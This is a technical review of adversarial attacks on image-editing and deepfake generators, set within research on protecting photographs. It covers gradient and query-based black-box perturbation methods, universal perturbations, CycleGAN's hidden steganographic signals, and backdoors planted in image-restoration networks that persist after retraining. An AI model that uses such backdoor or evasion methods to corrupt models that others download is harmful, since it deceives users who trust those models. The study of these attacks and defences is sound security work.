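Suppose one output value is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker may change each input by 0.05. If she raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, each change adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the output, and together they raise it by 50. If she picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 100 here, so the output moves by only about 0.5.

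With four times as many inputs, the matched pattern would move the output by 200 and the random one by about 1. No single value would change by more than 0.05, so the perturbation would be no easier to see. In this simple model, a matched pattern is about 220 times as effective as a random one for a photograph with 49,152 colour values. This fits the finding that random noise did not stop the edits.

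Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed this explanation for classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent-looking. A weighted sum responds to whatever matches its weights, even if other signals in the picture are far stronger.

The arithmetic is certain for a simple weighted sum, but real networks are more complicated. Many are piecewise linear, which means the output is exactly a weighted sum within one region of possible inputs, and the weights change at the region's border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a way to find every border that a straight line crosses, and used it to test the linear explanation on classifiers. The explanation assumes that a picture and its perturbed version lie in the same region.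 In the tests they lay in different regions, and lines in the FGSM direction tended to cross more borders than lines in random directions.

This counts against the strict form of the explanation. However, the weights may change only slightly at each border, and the small contributions would then still add up. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) supports this possibility. It proves that, with high probability, the gradient changes little close to a given input in convolutional networks that output a single number and have randomly drawn final weights.

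Neither result concerns generators. Repeated attack steps worked much better than a single step on CycleGAN, but that doesn't show that the generator is non-linear. The attack maximises a squared distance, whose slope changes from step to step even if the generator is linear.

### How much can a generator amplify a change?

The Lipschitz constant measures the greatest possible amplification. For a generator G, it is the smallest number K for which

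‖G(x₁) − G(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to keep this number small, describes it as the "worst-case gain". If K is 10, no change to the input can grow more than tenfold on its way to the output.

K depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. In the example with 10,000 inputs, K is 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 if size means the largest single change. With Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the same perturbation has size 5, and K is 10. Constants from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

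Depth can increase the amplification. *CARTL* (2021) explains that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit for the whole network. Ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by up to 1,024. The true figure may be much lower, because the change that one layer amplifies most may not be the one that the next layer amplifies most.

An upper limit on K can serve as a safety certificate: if the input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most Kε. This bound is pessimistic, because there may be no permitted input that changes the output that much. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the idea to networks that label every pixel of an image and so, like image-to-image translation models, have large outputs.

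Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, calculated such limits for several image generators. Computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks, so their method tracks the range of values and gradients that each layer could produce. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on small colour pictures, they calculated that the sum of all the output changes is at most about 2.1 million times the largest input change, compared with 46 million times using an older method.

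Spread over the picture's 3,072 colour values, even the better figure comes to almost 700 per value. An input change of 0.05 could then shift the average colour value by 34, but a colour value's full range is only 1 or 2, so the certificate rules out nothing for a change of that size. DCGAN also starts from random numbers rather than a picture. So do the generators studied in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which uses a local version of the constant that has to hold only around most inputs.

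Successful attacks give a lower limit on how much translation models can amplify a small change to their input. Dividing the average output change that Ruiz and colleagues measured by their perturbation budget of 0.05 gives an amplification of about 23 for StarGAN, 16 for CycleGAN making imitation Monets, 8 for CycleGAN turning zebras into horses, and 3 for GANimation, assuming that input and output use the same colour scale. The true maximums could be much higher, since a better attack might find a more damaging perturbation.

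### Realistic detail from an incomplete input

Some of this amplification may be unavoidable. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved a result about networks that reconstruct a picture from a degraded one, for example by sharpening a blurred photograph. It applies when the input does not fully determine the correct output and the network always gives the same output for the same input. In that case

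K ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants. W measures how far the network's pairs of inputs and outputs are, as a collection, from real pairs. A small W means that the outputs look real and also fit their inputs. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit.

Pix2pix can generate street scenes from label maps, which do not specify the colour of a bus. If half of all real buses are red and half are blue, a generator that imitates real photographs perfectly must paint half of its buses red and half blue. Since pix2pix ignores its random noise, the colour can depend only on the map. Tiny differences between maps must therefore determine the colour, so two nearly identical maps can produce very different buses. Painting every bus the same colour would make the generator more stable but its images less realistic.

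Ohayon and colleagues tested the prediction on networks that enlarge photographs fourfold. They changed each input pixel by at most one grey level and measured the effect on the output. Networks whose results were more realistic and closer to the input generally amplified the change more. However, the main plots leave out the networks furthest from this trend.

In a second experiment, they shrank 1,000 celebrity portraits to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them with GFPGAN, a face restorer trained with a discriminator. They then perturbed the small pictures so that the restored faces would look female to a classifier. The share that a different classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%, and some faces acquired make-up or jewellery. The attack failed on a network trained on the same data using only pixel differences, where the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This is good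 evidence that training a network for realism can make it easier to manipulate, though the two networks also differ in design.

Ohayon and colleagues list image-to-image translation among the tasks still to be tested. Their theorem probably matters most when the input is a label map, which leaves much of the output image undetermined. It may explain less about StarGAN, since a photograph of a black-haired woman already determines most of what she should look like with blond hair.

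Unpaired training can add a related pressure when the two sets of images differ in content. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of translating scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto* into Cityscapes photographs, which contain more trees. The discriminator rewards outputs with as many trees as the real photographs, so the generator may turn patches of sky into trees. Jia and colleagues added a loss that penalises changes in content when random noise disturbs the generator's internal values, and report fewer such errors. They wanted more faithful translations, and random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

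### How CycleGAN hides a photograph in a map

Cycle consistency rewards sensitivity more directly. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, G, turned photographs into maps, and the other, F, turned maps back into photographs. A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so F should be unable to recover those details, yet the photographs it recovered were almost identical to the originals. In one example, F exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

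To find the missing information, Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated map. This revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked uniform. A real map showed no such pattern after the same treatment. They then added random noise to generated maps before passing them to F. A noise level of about 3 out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the recovered photograph. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the recovery. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels and not in the visible map.

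Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree onto a grass field in two places, one at a time, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, F produced a photograph with both trees. Doubling or halving a change had a roughly proportional effect. At least for these very faint signals, the generator behaves much like a weighted sum, as the linear explanation requires.

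"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" used gradients to alter a map so that F, the network that turns maps into aerial photographs, would produce a chosen photograph. This worked from almost any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The search resembles CycleGAN's own training, which adjusts G, the network that makes the maps, until its maps cause F to return a particular photograph. In effect, training produces adversarial inputs for F, and because F is learning too, it becomes more responsive to them. Consistent with this, the perturbation needed for a convincing result shrank as training went on.

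### Two ways to discourage hiding

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, call this behaviour a self-adversarial attack and proposed two remedies. The first adds random noise, Δ, to the translated picture before the return journey:

L = ‖F(G(x) + Δ) − x‖₁

Noise about as strong as the hidden signal scrambles that signal, so hiding information no longer lowers the loss. The second remedy is an additional "guess discriminator", which receives the original picture and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the fake. An ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a generated version of the same scene together, so Bashkirova and colleagues expected this one to detect the effects of hiding more easily.

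They tested both remedies on game scenes and their label maps, on aerial photographs and maps, and on computer-generated videos in which one actor replaces another. Their sensitivity score adds up the damage to the reconstruction as they add more random noise to the translated picture. To measure how much the reconstruction relies on faint hidden signals, they erased those signals by replacing each colour in a generated map with the nearest colour from real maps, then recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. A lower score is better on both measures.

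| Task and score | CycleGAN | With noise | With guess discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game scenes: sensitivity | 446.9 | 94.2 | 212.6 |
| Game scenes: hiding | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Aerial photographs: sensitivity | 251.2 | 222.2 | 235.4 |
| Aerial photographs: hiding | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Actors: sensitivity | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Adding noise cut sensitivity by 79% on game scenes and 83% on actors, but by only 12% on aerial photographs. The guess discriminator reduced information hiding on aerial photographs by about two thirds, but sensitivity by only 6%. Hidden information is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of sensitivity, even in CycleGAN. Both remedies improved the translations slightly on game scenes and aerial photographs, and more clearly on actors.

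The result on game scenes is harder to interpret because Bashkirova and colleagues also lowered the weight of cycle consistency there. The weights were 10 in both directions for the standard model, 5 and 3 for the version with noise, and 1.5 and 1 for the version with the guess discriminator. Part of the improvement may come from this change, although lowering the weights without either remedy made the translations unreliable.

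In the actor videos, each frame of one actor has exactly one counterpart, so the generator has no need to hide information. Surprisingly, the tests still showed signs of hiding, so hiding does not require an imbalance between the two sets of pictures.

*StegoGAN* (2024) instead passes information that doesn't belong in the translated picture through the network's internal values. It also adds noise to the picture so that the generator can't hide the information there.

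### Does hiding explain the attacks?

The experiments show convincingly that CycleGAN hides information and that the return generator becomes sensitive to faint signals. They provide less evidence that this is why perturbing a photograph protects it. Bashkirova and colleagues used random noise instead of computed perturbations, and they added it to the translated picture, not to the photograph a user would submit. Chu and colleagues did use computed perturbations, but did not compare CycleGAN with a similar model trained without cycle consistency. CycleGAN's pictures presumably also became more realistic during training, and the theorem by Ohayon and colleagues suggests that this alone could increase its sensitivity.

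StarGAN may be especially vulnerable because it uses the same generator to edit an image and to reconstruct the original. Any sensitivity to faint traces that the generator learns during reconstruction could also affect its edits. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Comparing models suggests that cycle consistency is at most a contributing cause. Pix2pixHD trains on paired images and has no cycle-consistency loss, yet every repeated-step attack on it succeeded. GANimation has a cycle-consistency loss with the same weight of 10 as in CycleGAN and StarGAN, but it was the most resistant of the four models that Ruiz and colleagues tested.

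### Can an attention mask limit the damage?

GANimation's resistance may come from the way it assembles its output. Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues (2018), in *GANimation*, modified a CycleGAN-style generator so that its last layer produces two things: a picture with new colours, C, and an attention mask, A. The program combines them with the original photograph, x:

output = (1 − A) · C + A · x

The mask A has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Where A is 1, the output copies the photograph, and where A is 0, it uses only new colours. The generator can therefore add a smile by repainting the mouth and leaving the hair and background unchanged.

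Suppose A is 0.9 at a forehead pixel and a perturbation changes the new colour there by 100 grey levels. If the mask stays the same, the output changes by only 10 levels, plus at most about 5 from the perturbation in the copied photograph. Without a mask, the output would change by the full 100. The protection is incomplete because the generator also computes the mask from the photograph, so an attacker can try to lower A on the forehead and expose more of the damaged colours.

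An attacker can also push the mask A toward 1. If A becomes 1 everywhere, the model returns the photograph unchanged. Pumarola and colleagues found that this happened easily during training and added a penalty to prevent it. This tendency could explain why nullifying attacks on GANimation worked so well, even with the wrong expression, while distorting attacks often failed.

However, in *CMUA-Watermark*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked AGGAN, another face editor that uses attention masks, and counted 99.88% of the attacks on CelebA portraits as successful. They scored only the pixels that the normal edit changes strongly, which avoids the averaging over the whole image that may have made GANimation look more resistant than it was.

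Even so, AGGAN's damaged pictures remained more convincing than StarGAN's. Huang and colleagues ran the outputs through a program that checks whether a picture shows a real face. The attack reduced the share that passed with high confidence from 66% to 21% for StarGAN, but only from 66% to 56% for AGGAN. A mask may therefore confine the damage to the edited area without preventing it there. This remains a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways, and neither group trained the same generator with and without a mask.

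## What access does an attacker need?

Most of the attacks described so far require a copy of the model, because the attacker needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient. The woman in the photograph can download StarGAN, but not the model behind an app or a website. Black-box attacks don't require a copy. The attacker either submits pictures to the model or has no contact with it at all, but these attacks take more effort or work less reliably. Someone who can interfere with a model's training has more power than any of these attackers, and can plant a new weakness.

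### Estimating the gradient from queries

In *Attack as the Best Defense* (2021), Yeh and colleagues attack a model using only queries, submitting pictures and looking at the outputs. Their attack nullifies the model's edit rather than distorting the output, because distortion may damage the wrong part of the picture. If it ruins only the background of a DeepNude picture, someone can crop out the background and keep the fake nude.

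The attack looks for a perturbed photograph x* that minimises

L(x*) = ‖T(x*) − x₀‖²

where T is the translation model and x₀ is the original photograph. This is the same nullifying objective as in the white-box case, with squared differences as the measure of distance.

The attacker can measure this loss for any picture by submitting it. To find out which way to change the picture, she picks a random direction u, which assigns a small shift to every colour value. She submits the picture once with a tiny amount δ of this pattern added and once with the same amount subtracted, and compares the two losses. After repeating this for many directions, she combines the results:

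ĝ = average over u of  [L(x* + δu) − L(x* − δu)] / 2δ · u

To estimate the gradient, the attacker multiplies each direction by the rate at which it raises the loss, which reverses any direction that lowers it, and averages the results. Suppose the loss is the output of the earlier two-pixel model, 3a − 2b. The direction (0.6, 0.8) raises it at a rate of 0.2, so it contributes (0.12, 0.16). The direction (0.6, −0.8) raises it at a rate of 3.4 and contributes (2.04, −2.72). The average is (1.08, −1.28), while the true gradient is (3, −2). Two random directions were enough to get the signs right, and more would bring the ratio between the two components closer to the true one.

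A photograph has tens of thousands of colour values, so an attacker learns very little from testing each random direction. Adjusting the values one at a time would be worse, since attacks of that kind usually need more than a million queries, according to Yeh and colleagues.

### Steps that run into the limit

As in the white-box attacks, the program clips the picture after each step. Yeh and colleagues argue that this harms the search in two ways. If g is the true gradient and Π(ĝ) is the estimated step after clipping, then

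g · (Π(ĝ) − ĝ) ≤ 0  and  ‖Π(ĝ)‖ ≤ ‖ĝ‖

The left-hand formula means that clipping can only reduce a step's progress along the true gradient, and the right-hand one means that it can only shorten the step.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise 3a − 2b, and a has already reached its limit. The planned step raises a by 0.03 and lowers b by 0.02, which would raise the output by 0.13. Clipping cancels the change in a, so the output rises by only 0.04. The step now points along b alone, and its length has fallen from 0.036 to 0.020. (Strictly, clipping does harm only where the estimate has the right sign. Where the sign is wrong, it removes a mistake.)

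Their method, LaS-GSA (Limit-Aware Self-Guiding Gradient Sliding Attack), has a remedy for each problem. The limit-aware search scales the random directions to how far each colour value can still change, so it spends fewer queries on changes that clipping would undo. When clipping shortens a step, gradient sliding keeps moving along the boundary in the direction that remains open until it has covered roughly the planned distance. In the example, it would lower b by another 0.016. Sliding requires no extra queries.

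### A hint from the model

The third component, the self-guiding prior, gives the search a rough idea of where to look. The exact gradient of the loss is

∇L = 2Jᵀd,  with d = T(x*) − x₀

Here d is the change that the attacker wants to eliminate, which for the hair model is roughly the blond tint. J is a table of how strongly each output value responds to each input value, and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Calculating Jᵀd requires access to the network's parameters, but the attacker can estimate Jd by adding a little of the tint to the input and seeing how the output changes:

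Jd ≈ [T(x* + δd) − T(x*)] / δ

This estimate takes one extra query. It is a good substitute for Jᵀd if each output pixel depends mainly on the input pixel in the same place, because swapping J's rows and columns then changes little. That condition is plausible for a model that keeps the picture's layout. LaS-GSA tilts its random directions towards the estimate.

### Tens of thousands of queries for one photograph

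Yeh and colleagues tested the attack on their hair and glasses models and on a third CycleGAN, which turned blue shirts red in full-body photographs. They attacked 100 photographs per model, with a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and at most 100,000 queries per photograph. An attack succeeded if it scored at least 75 on this measure:

score = 100 × (1 − ‖T(x*) − x₀‖² / ‖T(x₀) − x₀‖²)

A score of 0 means the output is as far from the original as it would be without an attack, and 100 means the model returned the original exactly. At 75, the typical change per colour value is half of what it would be without the attack, so some of the edit may still be visible. The threshold comes from a test in which 50 people judged 100 samples.

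| Method | Blond hair | Glasses | Red shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaS-GSA | 85% (42,917) | 95% (40,298) | 40% (79,934) |
| Paired queries alone | 71% (53,237) | 88% (58,049) | 23% (85,969) |
| Paired queries with a substitute model | 69% (51,330) | 78% (81,580) | 23% (80,463) |
| Square patches at random positions | 23% (87,196) | 40% (60,194) | 25% (80,778) |

The numbers in brackets are average queries per photograph, with each failure apparently counted as 100,000. If so, the successful LaS-GSA attacks took about 33,000 queries on average for hair, 37,000 for glasses and 50,000 for shirts. The attack failed more often than it succeeded on the shirt model, which is the closest of the three to DeepNude, the main motivation for the work.

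Guidance from a substitute model didn't help, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target. Yeh and colleagues suggest that gradients transfer poorly between translation models because the output is a whole picture instead of a label. However, they trained the substitutes on only 100 pictures, so a better substitute might have helped.

On the hair model, sliding alone raised the success rate from 71% to 76%, and the self-guiding prior alone raised it to 81%. Using both raised it to 84%, and adding the limit-aware search brought it to 85%. Without sliding, the limit-aware search made the result slightly worse. Correcting for clipping therefore made little practical difference, though the proof that clipping misdirects the search may be right.

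Progress also slows. In one example, the score reached 40 after about 1,000 queries and 67 after 10,600, but reached 75 only after 31,700 and 94 only after the full 100,000.

This attack would face obstacles on a real website. At one query per second, an average attack on the hair model would take 12 hours, and the woman would have to send thousands of copies of her photograph to the service she distrusts. Rounding is another obstacle. With δ = 0.001, each query shifts most colour values by far less than one grey level. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so they would lose almost all of these shifts. In the experiments, the attacker can apparently send unrounded numbers straight to the model. She could use a larger δ, but the estimate would probably be less accurate.

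### Reusing what earlier attacks found

A service that protects many photographs by attacking the same model can use information from earlier attacks in later ones. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) introduced a method for this, LUP, in *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*.

In the "leaking phase", LUP attacks a small set of photographs with SimBA, an existing method that needs no gradient. SimBA raises one randomly chosen colour value and keeps the change if the loss improves. If it doesn't, SimBA tries lowering the value, and then moves on to the next. LUP then runs a principal component analysis on the resulting perturbations to find the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. In the "exploitation phase", it attacks new photographs in the same way, but adds or subtracts a whole pattern at a time. After 20 failures in a row,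 it goes back to single colour values.

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues refined this into Leaking Transferable Perturbations (LTP) in *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks* (2023). LTP differs mainly in its leaking phase, which uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate gradients from paired queries. The team nullified three expressions in GANimation and distorted five edits in StarGAN, with at most 10,000 queries per attack.

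| Method | GANimation: queries | Success | StarGAN: queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 598 | 98.8% | 1,001 | 99.8% |
| SimBA | 551 | 97.9% | 444 | 100% |
| Square patches | 531 | 98.8% | 3,856 | 98.7% |
| LUP | 393 | 98.6% | 313 | 100% |
| LTP | 231 | 98.8% | 136 | 100% |

LTP needed fewer than 20 queries for about half of the GANimation pictures, so the model must be sensitive to many of the same directions in different pictures.

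These averages exclude the leaking phase. For StarGAN, LTP first attacked ten photographs with five edits each, averaging 928 queries per attack, or about 46,000 in total. Each later attack takes 308 fewer queries than SimBA, so LTP uses fewer queries overall after about 150 later attacks (somewhat sooner if the photographs in the leaking phase also needed protection). SimBA is therefore better for protecting a single photograph. For a service protecting 100,000 photographs against GANimation, Ruiz and colleagues estimated that LUP would need 39.4 million queries in total and SimBA 55.1 million.

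The 136 queries can't be compared directly with the roughly 40,000 that LaS-GSA needed, because the tasks were very different. White-box tests showed that StarGAN is easy to distort and GANimation is easy to nullify. On StarGAN, the attack could also stop as soon as the distortion score reached 0.05, a small fraction of what white-box attacks achieve. The limit on the perturbation also differed, applying to the total size of the change instead of to each colour value, so a few values could change a lot.

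Ruiz and colleagues ran LaS-GSA on GANimation, where it took 3,767 queries and succeeded 82.1% of the time. To fit it into their comparison, they removed its perturbation budget, so its limit-aware search and gradient sliding had little effect. The result suggests that LTP is considerably more efficient, but it doesn't test LaS-GSA as designed.

Sending many queries can make an attack easier to detect as well as more expensive. A website could notice tens of thousands of nearly identical uploads and slow or block them. A few hundred would be less conspicuous, but a service that used the attack to protect people's photographs would still have to send that many for each one.

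### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who can't query the target model at all has to craft the adversarial input on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. Ruiz and colleagues object that this usually requires a rough idea of the target network and the edit it makes, as well as tens of thousands of labelled images.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Against DeepFake Face Swapping*, don't need to guess which edit will be made. They reason that swapping a face or changing its hair is close to redrawing it, so they use an autoencoder, which rebuilds a face from a compressed representation, as their substitute. They also train it on slightly rotated, scaled or shifted faces so that a perturbation can't rely only on the exact position of each pixel.

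They then train a generator to produce a perturbation for any face. The training rewards perturbations that change both the substitute model's internal representation of the face and the face it reconstructs. A second generator learns to recover the perturbation from the perturbed image, and two discriminators evaluate the results. After training, the woman needs no access to the stranger's model.

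A perturbation that fits the substitute too closely may exploit quirks that other models lack. Dong and colleagues therefore add a step that starts from a slightly randomised picture and pushes its internal representation in roughly the same direction as the generator's perturbation did. This step deliberately sacrifices some strength against the substitute in the hope that the attack will work better on other models.

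The new method was tested on face-swapping models trained on 6,274 pictures of 78 people, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 grey levels. Damage was measured by comparing the face swap made from a protected photograph with the one made from the untreated photograph, using SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. Lower scores mean more damage. PGD scored 0.788, the best existing method 0.750, and the new method 0.731. Without the final step, the new method's generator scored 0.761, slightly worse than the best existing method.

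The same approach also damaged the output of attribute editors. StarGAN was again the easiest target, with an average SSIM of 0.591, compared with 0.796 for GANimation, 0.841 for AttGAN and 0.864 for SaGAN. Dong and colleagues show examples with obvious damage, but they set no threshold for success, and it is hard to know whether an average of 0.841 would stop a stranger from using the picture. The perturbations also made fakes slightly easier to catch, raising the accuracy of five deepfake detectors by 1.4 to 4.9 percentage points.

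### One pattern for every face and four models

The methods above compute a new perturbation for each photograph, but the CMUA-Watermark is a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that anyone can add to any face. Huang and colleagues designed it to work against StarGAN, AGGAN, AttGAN and HiSD at once. Making the pattern requires white-box access to all four models, but adding it to a photograph requires no model access and almost no computation.

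Different faces and models require different changes. The method handles the differences between faces by averaging. For each model, it takes a batch of 64 faces and computes the sign of the gradient for every colour value of every face. If the signs indicate raising a certain value for 40 faces and lowering it for 24, the average is (40 − 24) / 64 = 0.25, which weakly favours raising it. Changes that suit most faces remain, while those that suit only one mostly cancel out. PGD then uses these averages to build a pattern P for that model.

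To combine the models, the method goes through them one after another and blends each new pattern into the shared one, W:

W ← αW + (1 − α)P

The weight α sets how much of the old pattern remains. If α were 0.5, the most recent model would account for half of W and the one before it for a quarter. The attack on the next model also starts from the updated W, so each search begins with a pattern that already works to some extent against the others.

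One model can still dominate the shared pattern. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the step size chosen for each model determines how strongly that model affects the pattern. Huang and colleagues used a search program that tried up to 1,000 combinations of step sizes, using the results so far to choose the next one.

The adversarial pattern was made from 128 faces and tested on the 19,962 faces of the CelebA test set, including those 128. An attack counted as successful if it changed the edited area by more than a fixed threshold.

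| Model | Plain PGD | Blending only | Tuned steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 84.5% | 27% | 99.0% | 100% |
| AGGAN | 99.7% | 92% | 100% | 99.9% |
| AttGAN | 1.5% | 82.5% | 20.4% | 87.1% |
| HiSD | 0.1% | 0% | 5.0% | 99.9% |

"Blending" here includes both averaging over faces and combining models. Plain PGD produced a pattern that worked against StarGAN and AGGAN but did almost nothing to the other two models. On HiSD, neither improvement worked alone, but together they succeeded almost every time. The finished pattern also worked on faces from a different collection, with success rates between 94% and 100%.

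The adversarial perturbation that Huang and colleagues made from 128 faces also works very well on thousands of new ones. They tested it only on the four models they had used to make it, so their results don't show whether it works on other models. It is more realistic to assume that a stranger will use a different model, and later benchmarks include this case.

### Planting a weakness during training

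An attacker who can influence the training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. She teaches the network a hidden response, called a backdoor, to a particular pattern, called a trigger. Backdoors are of little use to someone whose photograph is being altered with a stranger's model, because she has no control over that model, but they threaten anyone who downloads a model that someone else has trained.

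*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, distinguishes attackers who can only alter the training data from those who carry out the training themselves. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) assume the second, more powerful kind of attacker, who trains an image-to-image network and offers it for download. The network processes ordinary pictures correctly, but when the trigger is present, it returns a picture the attacker has chosen, whatever the input shows. Jiang and colleagues used a picture of a bug.

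The trigger is a universal perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 15 grey levels. The attacker computes it so that it already pushes the network towards the chosen picture, which makes the hidden response easier to learn without harming normal performance. The network then trains on both ordinary and triggered examples.

Researchers planted backdoors in five networks that remove noise from photographs. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the outputs and the noise-free originals was 0.884 to 0.917 for the normal networks and 0.875 to 0.915 for the backdoored ones, so a user who tested a downloaded network on ordinary pictures would have little reason to suspect it. When the input contained the trigger, the output matched the attacker's chosen picture almost perfectly, with an SSIM above 0.998 for every network. A backdoor therefore gives the attacker nearly full control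 of the output, whereas an ordinary distorting attack can only damage it.

A less conspicuous version targets whatever program uses the picture next. The network still removes the noise, but when the trigger is present it also adds a faint perturbation that makes image classifiers mislabel the picture. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the user has. In tests on three classifiers not used to make the perturbation, the attack succeeded in 72% to 86% of cases. These classifiers already mislabelled about a third of pictures denoised without the trigger, so the trigger may not have caused all the errors. Against classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations, the success rate fell to between 36% and 46%.

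Simple countermeasures did not remove the backdoor. Reducing the number of colour levels in the input had little effect on it, and compressing the input harmed normal performance more than it harmed the attack. Jiang and colleagues also retrained the networks on clean pictures, a tenth as many as in the original training set. After 50 passes through these pictures, the triggered output still matched the chosen picture with an SSIM of at least 0.998.

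The study by Jiang and colleagues is strong evidence about networks that restore photographs, but only indirect evidence about face editors. They explicitly exclude GANs, although one of their five networks, ESRGAN, comes from earlier work that trained it with a discriminator. They cite other researchers who planted backdoors in GANs by changing the losses of the generator and discriminator.

Later work covers newer systems. *TrojanEdit* (2024) plants backdoors in models that edit a picture according to written instructions, where the trigger can be in the text as well as the picture. In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) combine a GAN with a network that produces faint triggers, which they also test on a diffusion-based editor. They found that poisoned outputs can look better than clean ones, so good image quality doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. However, they measured the attack's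 success with a score they designed themselves, so their results are hard to compare with other work.

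## Can the model be made robust, or the perturbation removed?

Any published method that makes a translation model robust, or cleans its input, is likely to help forgers as well as legitimate users. Hospitals and carmakers want faint patterns in their scans and camera images to have no effect on the model's output, and a forger wants the same for a downloaded photograph that is protected by such a pattern.

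The two cases differ in who acts first, though. The woman in the photograph has to choose her perturbation before she posts the picture, and the forger can then try different defences until an edit works. A hospital installs its model first, so a saboteur can study the defence before acting. A defence that only works when the attacker doesn't expect it may be good enough for the forger, but the hospital needs one that holds up against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts the attack. Researchers call a test against such an attacker an adaptive evaluation.

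### Training on perturbed pictures

Early work was mostly about ordinary noise. In *Robust Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Chrysos, Kossaifi and Zafeiriou (2018) gave the generator a second pathway during training. The first pathway turns a damaged picture into a clean one, and the second compresses and rebuilds clean pictures. Both use the same decoder, which should make it less likely to produce implausible pictures. On small face pictures with a quarter of their colour values missing, one step of FGSM lowered the output's structural similarity to the original (SSIM) from 0.803 to 0.756 for an ordinary network and from 0.834 to 0.805 for the new one. This was a side experiment with a weak attack, and Chrysos and colleagues note that they designed neither network to resist adversarial examples.

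Adversarial training addresses the problem directly by including attacks in the training data. (Every GAN trains against an adversary, but here "adversarial" refers to the perturbations.) Researchers first used it for classifiers, and Ruiz and colleagues adapted it to translation models. In the simpler version, only the generator's input changes:

L = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + η, c)))]

This is StarGAN's usual adversarial loss with a perturbation η added to the photograph. If the perturbation ruins the edited face, the discriminator classifies the result as fake and the generator's loss rises. Training then adjusts the generator until it produces realistic faces from perturbed photographs too. The formula only rewards realism, so StarGAN's other losses are still needed to turn the hair blond and keep the person the same.

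The second version also perturbs what the discriminator receives:

L = E[log D(x + η₁)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + η₂, c) + η₃))]

Here η₁ perturbs the real photograph, η₂ the generator's input photograph, and η₃ the finished edit. One plausible reason to include the discriminator is that the generator learns from its gradient. If faint patterns can fool the discriminator, the generator may learn to produce them instead of better faces.

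Ruiz and colleagues trained StarGAN in both ways, using ten-step PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.1, then attacked the models with half that budget. They also tried blurring the photograph before the model edited it. The evaluation was adaptive, since the attacker knew about every defence, including the exact blur. The table gives the share of edits that the attack disrupted and the average damage, measured by the L2 score, for which 0.05 counts as a success.

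| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Mean L2 score, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| Training, generator only | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Training, generator and discriminator | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Generator-only training plus blur | 21.6% | 61.2% | 0.099 |
| Generator-and-discriminator training plus blur | 10.4% | 37.2% | 0.062 |

Neither kind of training does much on its own to reduce PGD's success rate, but training both networks cut the average damage score to about a seventh, which lowers the typical error from roughly 126 grey levels to 47. Most of these edits still counted as disrupted, but they were no longer almost completely ruined, as they are with an undefended StarGAN.

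With training and blur combined, 62.8% of the edits stayed below the threshold, but the average score was above it, so a minority of the pictures must have been heavily damaged. A forger could tolerate this because he can discard the failures and try another photograph, but a hospital could hardly accept a model that a known attack disrupts more than a third of the time.

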